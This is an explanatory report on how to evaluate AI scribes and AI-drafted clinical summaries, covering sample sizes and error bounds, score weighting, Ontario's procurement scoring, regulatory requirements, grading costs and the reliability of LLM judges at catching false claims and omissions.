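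To find out why two audits disagree, an evaluator can ask both teams to grade the same small set of notes, first under their own rules and then under each other's. If the teams agree under their own rules, the original audits probably differed because the documents were different. If the results converge only when the teams use the same rules, the difference in rules caused most of the disagreement. If the results still differ, the graders are probably noticing different errors or applying the same rules differently.

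## Setting the sample size, the weights and the pass mark

The evaluator has to decide how many documents to grade, how much each quality counts and what result is good enough. These decisions are best written down before grading starts, because an evaluator who has seen the results can easily find a rule that the favoured product passes.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose graders check 50 notes from an AI scribe and find no serious error. A scribe that makes a serious error in 5% of its notes would still produce 50 clean ones in a row about one time in 13. If the true share of notes with a serious error is *p*, the chance that *n* independent notes are all clean is

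(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Clean notes | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
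|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Whether a serious-error rate of 1% is low enough depends partly on how many documents the system will write. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a national programme in Canada that pays for scribe licences has supported about 1.2 million patient encounters a month. At one note per encounter, that rate would mean 12,000 notes with serious errors every month.

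A rule that allows no errors often fails good products. The table shows three rules that are equally likely to pass a scribe that makes a serious error in 1% of notes. It also shows how often each rule would pass a scribe that makes one in only 0.2% of notes.

| Notes graded | Serious errors allowed | Chance that the 1% scribe passes | Chance that the 0.2% scribe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
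| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

With a sample of 299 notes, the better scribe fails the evaluation almost half the time. A larger sample costs more, but it makes the evaluator less likely to reject a good product.

The evaluator has to choose one of these rules before starting. Suppose a team plans for 299 clean notes, finds one error, and then grades another 174 to see whether the product can pass under the second rule. This gives the 1% scribe two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

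These calculations treat a note as clean if the graders found no serious errors in it. If graders catch only 60% of serious errors, an upper limit of 1% on notes with a detected error becomes about 1.7% on notes that actually contain one. The limit also applies only to the kinds of document in the sample. If 300 clean notes include 10 from children's appointments, the upper limit for children's notes is 26%.

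### Several notes from one consultation

The formula assumes that each note is an independent test of the scribe. Evaluators often have more notes than consultations, because they play the same recording to several products or to one product several times. Fox and colleagues, for instance, generated 565 notes from 142 consultations. If a patient mumbles the name of a drug, a scribe may get it wrong on every run. If the recording is easy, ten runs may produce ten error-free notes but provide very little evidence about how the scribe would perform with other patients.

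A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the repetition matters. If each consultation supplies *m* notes, and *r* measures how alike the results from one consultation are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *n* notes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Take 300 clean notes, three from each of 100 consultations. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth 150 notes and the upper limit is about 2%. If *r* is 1, they are worth 100 and the limit is about 3%. An evaluator who has no idea what *r* is can simply count consultations. Notes from one doctor can also resemble one another, because the scribe hears the same accent and the same habits of speech, so 300 notes from three doctors are weaker evidence than 300 from sixty.

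Extra graders don't add documents either, although they may catch more errors. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had senior hospital physicians compare 100 pairs of hospital courses, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay. Two physicians judged each pair, and the researchers treated the 200 judgements as independent, citing the reviewers' agreement. This seems backwards, because the more two reviewers agree, the less information the second one adds. If the correlation *r* were 0.5, the 200 judgements would be worth about 133 independent ones. The reviewers gave exactly the same answer only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question, so the loss may have been smaller.

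The team chose 100 hospital stays because it only had the resources to edit and rate that many. Many evaluators do the same, which is fine as long as they work out what a sample of that size can show. A hundred pairs were enough to detect a moderate difference in how much editing the texts needed, but not to rule out a dangerous error in one in every fifty summaries.

### When one quality pays for another

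The same study shows what can go wrong when an evaluator adds scores together. At NYU Langone Health in New York, a tool built into the hospital's record system drafted hospital courses using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each text, which was either the AI draft or the original by the patient's own physicians. The senior physicians compared the edited versions. Neither group knew which texts the AI had drafted.

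The physicians compared each pair on four qualities. The scale ran from −10, if the physician's version was significantly better, to +10, if the AI version was.

| Quality | Average score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | <0.001 |
| Concise | −1.02 | 0.20 |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | 0.60 |
| Free of invented or wrong statements | −0.98 | 0.002 |
| Sum | +1.70 | 0.46 |

The sum showed no clear difference, so a hospital that saw only the sum would miss two clear differences in opposite directions. The AI versions were more complete, but they had more invented or wrong statements, even after a doctor had edited them. Reviewers thought the physician's version was freer of such statements in 52 of the 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and reviewers attributed many of the errors to awkward language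 and events in the wrong order.

Adding the scores gives a point of completeness the same weight as a point of accuracy. Nobody has to defend that choice on clinical grounds, because it comes from leaving the weights equal. In this study, accuracy would have needed about 2.7 times the weight of each other quality to bring the sum down to zero. The scores are a poor guide to current tools because the models are long out of date and GPT-4 could not take in the whole record. The tool therefore had to summarise summaries, which Small and colleagues blame for many of the errors in timing.

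Even when accuracy carries more weight, a product can make up for errors with other qualities, as in Viswanathan's Quality Index. The invented scores below are out of 100, and the hospital's pass mark is an average of 70.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55 | 92 |
| Completeness | 95 | 80 |
| Organisation | 96 | 78 |
| Brevity | 90 | 78 |
| Average, equal weights | 84.0 | 82.0 |
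| Average, accuracy counted twice | 78.2 | 84.0 |

With equal weights, the hospital would choose scribe A. Counting accuracy twice puts B ahead, but A still passes comfortably. If the hospital also requires at least 85 for accuracy, A fails no matter how good its headings are. The hospital can then rank the remaining products by their average.

The pass mark works best as a limit on the share of documents with a serious error, because an average accuracy score of 85 could mean that all the notes are slightly flawed or that most are excellent and a few contain serious errors. Serious omissions need a separate limit, since an AI scribe could otherwise meet the accuracy limit by writing very little.

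Products just above and just below a minimum may be equally good, with chance deciding which side they fall on. A larger sample helps with this. Graders who know the minimum may also be tempted to raise a borderline product's grade to meet it, so it helps not to tell them what the minimum is.

### How Ontario scored its AI scribes

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows how little accuracy can count in a real decision. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, scored products for a list from which doctors and other clinicians could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes the points available and the average scores of the 20 approved vendors. These are some of the criteria:

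| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum at this stage. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. But a vendor with no points for domestic presence could get at most 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else.

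The accuracy score came from tests with two simulated consultations, in which all 20 approved products made errors. Of the 17 products that missed key details about the patient's mental health, only six did so in both consultations. The other 11 missed them in just one, so if the test had used a single recording, the verdict on more than half of the products would have depended on which recording it was. Even two error-free notes would have been compatible with serious errors in as many as 78% of a product's notes.

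Vendors could also have manipulated the test easily. They took the recordings away, generated the notes themselves and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that the audit's most significant finding was the reliance on vendors' unverified claims, more so than the hallucinations that made headlines.

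Will Falk defended the programme in Canadian Healthcare Technology by pointing to the age of the tools, which dated from 2024, and to clinician review. CP24 reported that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, similarly told reporters that the errors arose in testing and that doctors make the final decisions.

A new product could pass with zero for accuracy just as easily under the same scoring, so the age of the tools does not justify it. Clinician review is a real safeguard, but how well a pass mark that relies on it works depends on how many errors busy doctors catch, which Ontario had not measured. If review is part of the case for buying a product, the evaluation should test the product and the review together.

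The auditor general recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, arguing that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave these matters enough emphasis. That argument is not very reassuring, because vendors had met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they complied. But Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future. These should help more than a higher weight would, because even if accuracy had been worth 8% of the points instead of 4%, a vendor could still have passed while scoring zero on it.

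### Willingness to sign and limits on errors

Another way to set a pass mark is to ask professionals whether they would sign the document. Imperial College London used this question in one of the largest blinded comparisons of discharge summaries (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, November 2026). Of the 1,294 hospital stays in the study, about half had a summary written by GPT-4o mini and the rest had the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which were AI-written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with minor changes at most.

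The same doctors also rated the harm that missing or incorrect information could do. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI-written clinical summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm, against 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

The two kinds of pass mark can lead to different judgements of the same summary. Doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries as acceptable to sign and rated 26.2% at 3 or more for potential harm, so at least 18% of the summaries fell into both groups.

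The doctors may have meant that they would correct the harmful part first, and even a dangerous error may need only a minor change, so they were not necessarily being careless. The question therefore measures how much work a draft needs more than how dangerous it is. The New York study also suggests this. Junior doctors there changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians', yet the AI versions ended up with more invented or wrong statements.

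Graders' answers also depend on the options the form gives them. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier pilot at the same hospitals, in which the team asked junior doctors whether they would be "willing to sign" their name to each summary. At first the doctors could answer only yes or no, and they refused 20 of 43 summaries (47%). The team then improved the instructions to the model and added the answer "yes, with minor changes", and refusals fell to 7 of 39 (18%). Better summaries and the new answer may each explain part of the fall, but the design can't separate their effects.

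In the pilot's final test, the doctors were willing to sign eight of nine summaries but rated the clinical summary accurate in only seven. So at least one doctor was willing to sign a summary with an inaccurate section, presumably after changing it. The sample is also so small that eight approvals out of nine are compatible with a true approval rate from about 57% to 98%.

The value of a signature as evidence depends on what the grader could check. The doctors in the pilot had the same clinical notes as the model, so they could look for unsupported statements. But the researchers had removed some nursing notes and other records that they considered less useful, so the doctors could not notice if a fact from those records was missing. The doctors had also helped to write the model's instructions, which gave them a stake in the result. Yesil reports that the larger study used the full health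 record for comparison. This makes a proper check possible, but asking graders only whether they would sign does not require them to look up each claim.

An error limit is a more direct test of safety, but a badly chosen one can also lead to a poor decision. Suppose a hospital had rejected any tool if more than 10% of its summaries scored 3 or more for harm. It would have rejected Imperial's AI and kept the clinicians' summaries, which scored worse. The Imperial study avoided this by testing whether the AI was at least about as good as current practice. But if current practice is bad enough, a tool can pass that test while doing a lot of harm.

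A sensible pass mark would use all three measures. For example, a hospital could grade notes from 473 randomly chosen consultations and accept a scribe only if no more than one note had a false statement that could change treatment. It could also require that serious omissions be no more common than in its doctors' own notes. To check that the tool would save work, it could require that doctors be willing to sign at least 80% of drafts with minor changes. Graders would have to check each claim to find the false statements, and the hospital would have to set the review standard in advance.

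### What regulators and professional bodies require

The main rules on AI-written documents require a person to take responsibility for the text, but leave the sample size and the acceptable number of errors to the organisation using the tool.

NHS England's guidance of April 2025 is among the more specific. It directs health services to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, and vendors must meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. NHS England's own tool for drafting discharge summaries, now in use at a London hospital trust, is also a Class I device, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers normally declare their own compliance, so registration is not evidence that an independent grader has measured the error rate. In Canada, scribes generally fall outside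 the medical-device rules, according to a participant in the meeting that the C.D. Howe Institute recorded.

Medicines regulators have concentrated on AI that produces evidence about drugs, but the European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI also calls for close human supervision when companies use AI to write product information, and for quality checks to make sure that all generated text is factually correct before submission. Taken literally, that is an error limit of zero, but the paper does not explain how a company should show that it has met the limit. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications sets out how to judge whether a model is credible enough for its purpose. It excludes AI that a company uses only to write a submission, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

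The EU AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include medical devices that need an outside body's approval and tools that help judges research facts and law. A scribe that needs no such approval, or a tool that drafts memos for a law firm, would usually fall outside the rules. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but the Act sets no figure. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

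Professional bodies mostly restate the duties of the person who signs. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, issued guidelines on reviewing AI scribe notes by hand. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, tells lawyers that how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. That is reasonable advice for a lawyer with one memo, but a firm deciding whether to buy the tool needs a number and will have to choose it itself.

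## What manual grading costs and what automated judges can take over

The cost of grading depends on the number of documents, the number of graders, the time each document takes and the graders' hourly rate. If two graders each spend 20 minutes on each of 50 documents, and their time costs $150 an hour, the bill is

50 × 2 × 20/60 × $150 = $5,000

Grading 300 documents by hand costs $30,000, before the cost of training the graders and settling their disagreements. The result applies only to the version of the system that wrote the documents. A new model, or even a change to its instructions, can change the error rate, so the evaluator has to grade a fresh sample. AI companies now release new models every few months, and sometimes weeks apart. A hospital that graded 300 documents every quarter to keep up would spend $120,000 a year.

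### Measured times and fees

The assumed 20 minutes is too long for some kinds of grading and much too short for others. The table uses times from published studies but still assumes two graders and the $150 rate.

| Task | Minutes per document, per grader | Cost of 50 documents | Cost of 300 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption above | 20 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Filling in the PDSQI-9 | 10 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
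| Checking 30 claims against a hospital record | 73 | $18,000 | $110,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate based on the 2.4 minutes per label in the VeriFact study. An example summary in that study is only a paragraph long but contains 30 claims. Searching the record probably takes most of the time, so checking a note against one short recording should be much faster.

Fees vary even more than grading times. Bologna and colleagues hired physicians through a freelance website for $25 an hour, which would cut the first budget from $5,000 to about $830. At the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid, having two doctors grade each of 450 notes would have cost about £4,500, though a flat fee per note gives graders a reason to hurry. A hospital that uses its own doctors can't expect prices this low, because it also loses the time they would have spent with patients.

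### Models that fill in the graders' form

An LLM judge, a language model that grades documents in place of a person, costs far less. Croxford and colleagues had several models score the AI-written summaries with the PDSQI-9, using the patients' original notes. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which has since been superseded. On 40 summaries, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, whereas ten minutes of a physician's time costs $25 at the rate above.

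The 0.818 comes from comparing the median of seven runs with the physicians' median, so it is a better guide to repeated runs than to a single run. It also covers the whole form, so it does not show how well the judge graded accuracy. Seven runs would still cost only about 35 cents.

Having several models discuss each summary lowered the best correlation to 0.768. In one case, o3-mini working alone gave a summary a 3 for organisation, the same as the physicians' median, because one event was out of order. In the discussion, two models cited the summary's chronological order as a strength and agreed on a 5.

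The judges described above had the source. In Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, three language models scored 48 notes of simulated appointments on a modified PDQI-9, but for eight of the ten items, including accuracy, they had only the note. The median scores were above 47 out of 50, but the researchers acknowledge that those eight items reflect plausibility and quality of language, because the models could not check the facts.

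To check for hallucinations, the judges compared each AI note with one that a doctor had dictated into speech-recognition software and corrected. The researchers automatically gave the doctors' notes full marks. If a doctor had missed a recognition error, the judges could have penalised a correct AI note for differing from the doctor's.

Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges was −0.433, which means they agreed less than they would by chance. If each judge gave every note the same score, but that score was different for each judge, alpha would be about −0.5. This suggests that the scores depended much more on which model was grading than on the note. All three models are now old, but a newer model could not check accuracy without the source either.

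### Judges against local clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan doctors. The judges and doctors graded answers to about 500 questions from community health workers, scoring them from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. Language models wrote some of the answers and local clinicians wrote the others. The study used short answers rather than documents, but the criteria included omissions, irrelevant content and clear communication.

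The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 matched them on two and was usually harsher, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on one and was usually more lenient. A pass mark chosen for one judge could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Even where a judge matched the doctors on a criterion, it may have disagreed with them about individual answers. A match meant only that the judge's average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the doctors' average, and two graders can have the same average while disagreeing about most answers. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a model and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two models.

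All the judges did badly on demographic bias. They gave nearly all of about 3,000 answers a perfect score for avoiding it, although the doctors thought some were biased. Combining the judges could not correct this shared weakness. The best combination matched the doctors on only five criteria, even though the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the doctors' scores.

Williams and colleagues put the cost of human grading at $9.17 per answer and that of Claude, the most expensive automated judge, at about 12 cents, a 75-fold difference. But the doctors graded six answers to each question, and the fee may have covered all six. In that case the difference would still be about 13-fold.

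### Automated claim checking

VeriFact, the claim checker built by Chung and colleagues, splits both the AI-written summary and the patient's record into short claims. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant claims from the record, and a language model labels the summary's claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports that the published version agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time at best.

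The program's higher percentage does not show that it checks facts better than a clinician, because the 88.5% compares one clinician with another, while the 93.2% compares the program with a standard based on the majority vote of three clinicians. When one of the three disagrees with the others, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The average clinician therefore disagrees with the majority only about half as often as two clinicians disagree with each other.

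An earlier version of the paper reports results for single claims and whole sentences separately, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the figures for AI-written summaries. The middle column is estimated from the first.

| Unit | Two clinicians agree | Average clinician matches the majority | VeriFact matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | About 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | About 92% | 92.7% |

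VeriFact did about as well as an average clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The comparison slightly favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. This is a good result for a program that used Llama 3.1, a free model from 2024.

As with human graders, high overall agreement can hide missed errors when most claims are true. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in the example summary as supported, so a program that marked every claim as supported would have agreed with it on 90% of them. Buyers should therefore ask what share of false claims a checker finds.

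Claim checkers work best before a doctor edits the draft. Even with the two negative labels merged, VeriFact's agreement fell to about 79% on the human-written summaries, which contained many facts from outside the available records. A doctor who adds something the patient said at the bedside would create the same problem. VeriFact also doesn't check for omissions.

### Why judges miss omissions

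In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues tested whether judges can find omissions. They needed complete notes, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited from public datasets differed materially from the matching transcripts. So they had models list the facts in each transcript, then repaired the notes to include them. They removed one fact from each of 293 copies of the repaired notes and added or altered something in 202 others.

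In the first test, a judge scored both the flawed note and the complete one. A judge that guessed would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. Across eight simple designs, judges ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. The researchers' own deployed judge was correct on 52% of omissions, and they had no commercial reason to understate its performance.

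In real use, a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a complete version for comparison. Some designs that required a yes or no on whether the note was faithful and complete flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. The question made the judges more likely to flag any note, but not much better at identifying incomplete ones. Changing the wording, taking several votes and using a program to rewrite the instructions did not solve the problem.

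Nothing in the note marks an omission, so the methods that worked had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One method did this in several steps and also graded each fact's importance. Another did it in a single request to a model that had more room to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
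|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge with few false alarms | 8.3% | Not reported | 6.5% |
| List and check in several steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one request | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The several-step method cost 45 cents per note, compared with less than 5 cents for the single request. The several-step method identifies the missing fact, so a grader can check it quickly, whereas the single request returns only a score. But it ranked notes with added or altered text poorly, so the several-step method needs a claim checker alongside it.

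Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the first method flagged none and the second flagged four. In most of the 57, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor might miss it.

The weakness also depends on the model. The simple judges had no reasoning time, and allowing it raised one judge's result on the paired test from 57% to 67%. A simple judge using a Gemini model flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Newer models may therefore do better, but in this study added or altered text was much easier to detect than omissions.

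People also miss omissions, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in Biro and colleagues' test caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors in AI-drafted messages.

### Whether human grades can validate a judge

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its grades with people's, but people make mistakes too, and a judge scores higher if it makes the same ones. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 errors and the human graders find 60. A judge that finds only those 60 will look perfect, while one that finds all 100 will appear to have raised 40 false alarms.

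Taking a vote removes some individual mistakes, but not shared ones such as the cardiac surgeons' trust in a faulty reference. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels used to test VeriFact as the "average judgement" of 27 clinicians. Those labels are a reasonable standard for a tool meant to imitate clinicians, but not for one meant to catch what clinicians miss. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a model may disagree with doctors because it is closer to the right answer.

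Planted errors are a good reply to this objection. If a researcher deletes a penicillin allergy from every part of a note, the researcher knows it is missing, so an automated judge that catches the omission gets credit even if every human grader missed it.

The design can still favour a judge that resembles the method used to plant the errors. Fox and colleagues used the same model to list the transcript's facts for building the test and for the several-step method. But a cruder method, with different instructions and a different model listing its facts, did about as well in the paired test. When the researchers repeated the listing on their own invented consultations, the model found 646 of the 650 facts on human-written lists it had not been shown. A physician also sided with the several-step method on all ten notes where it disagreed with a simple judge, but that physician was an author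 of the study, so the first two results are stronger evidence that the improvement was real.

Researchers can use planted errors to measure what an automated judge detects, but this does not show whether the errors matter, so people still have to decide what the judge should look for. The same physician reviewed ten facts that the several-step method had classified as critical and missing, and at first rated only one as critical. After considering more context, the physician rated six as critical and thought all ten were clinically important. Nobody outside the research team has checked whether doctors would consider the planted omissions documentation failures.

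### Dividing the work between models and people

It is sensible to have models screen every document and people check the flagged ones plus a random sample of the rest. The screening should include one judge for false claims and another for omissions. The evaluator has to set the flagging threshold using local documents. When Fox and colleagues applied their single-request method to real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 44.2% of notes in which their earlier review had found no error. With a new threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

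Suppose a judge with those last two rates screens 1,000 notes, of which 150 have an important omission.

| | Important omission | No important omission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 44 | 92 |
| Not flagged | 102 | 806 | 908 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Graders who read only the flagged notes would find 48 with omissions and might report a rate of 4.8%, when the true rate is 15%. If they also read 200 randomly chosen unflagged notes, they would find omissions in about 22. Scaling that up to all 908 unflagged notes gives about 100 with omissions, which brings the total to about 148. With a sample of this size, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 195. The estimate also assumes that the graders find every omission in the notes they read, so the evaluator still has to measure their detection rate.

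The random sample matters even more after the scribe changes. Suppose an update causes important omissions in another 100 notes, of a kind that the judge can't detect. The judge would still flag about 92 notes, as it did before the update. But the number of notes with omissions in the random sample would rise from about 22 to 43. The Rwandan study shows that judges can miss particular kinds of problem, because doctors who received only flagged answers would have received almost none for demographic bias.

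If one grader spends 20 minutes on each note, reading the 92 flagged notes and 200 others would cost $14,600, compared with $50,000 for all 1,000. The single-request judge would add less than $150, even if it were run three times on every note. The evaluator should mix the two groups and hide which notes the judge flagged, because graders may read less carefully if they know a note has already passed.

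Clinicians can also use their judgement to choose the key facts a summary should include, and leave models to check for omissions. In a study by Grolleau and colleagues, physicians chose the key facts and several models voted on whether each one was in the summary. The models' kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. This method only checks for facts that the clinicians listed, so it cannot replace the random sample.

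The judge needs retesting whenever its model or instructions change. An evaluator can do this by keeping a set of documents with planted errors. Running the single-request judge once on 500 notes would cost about $23.
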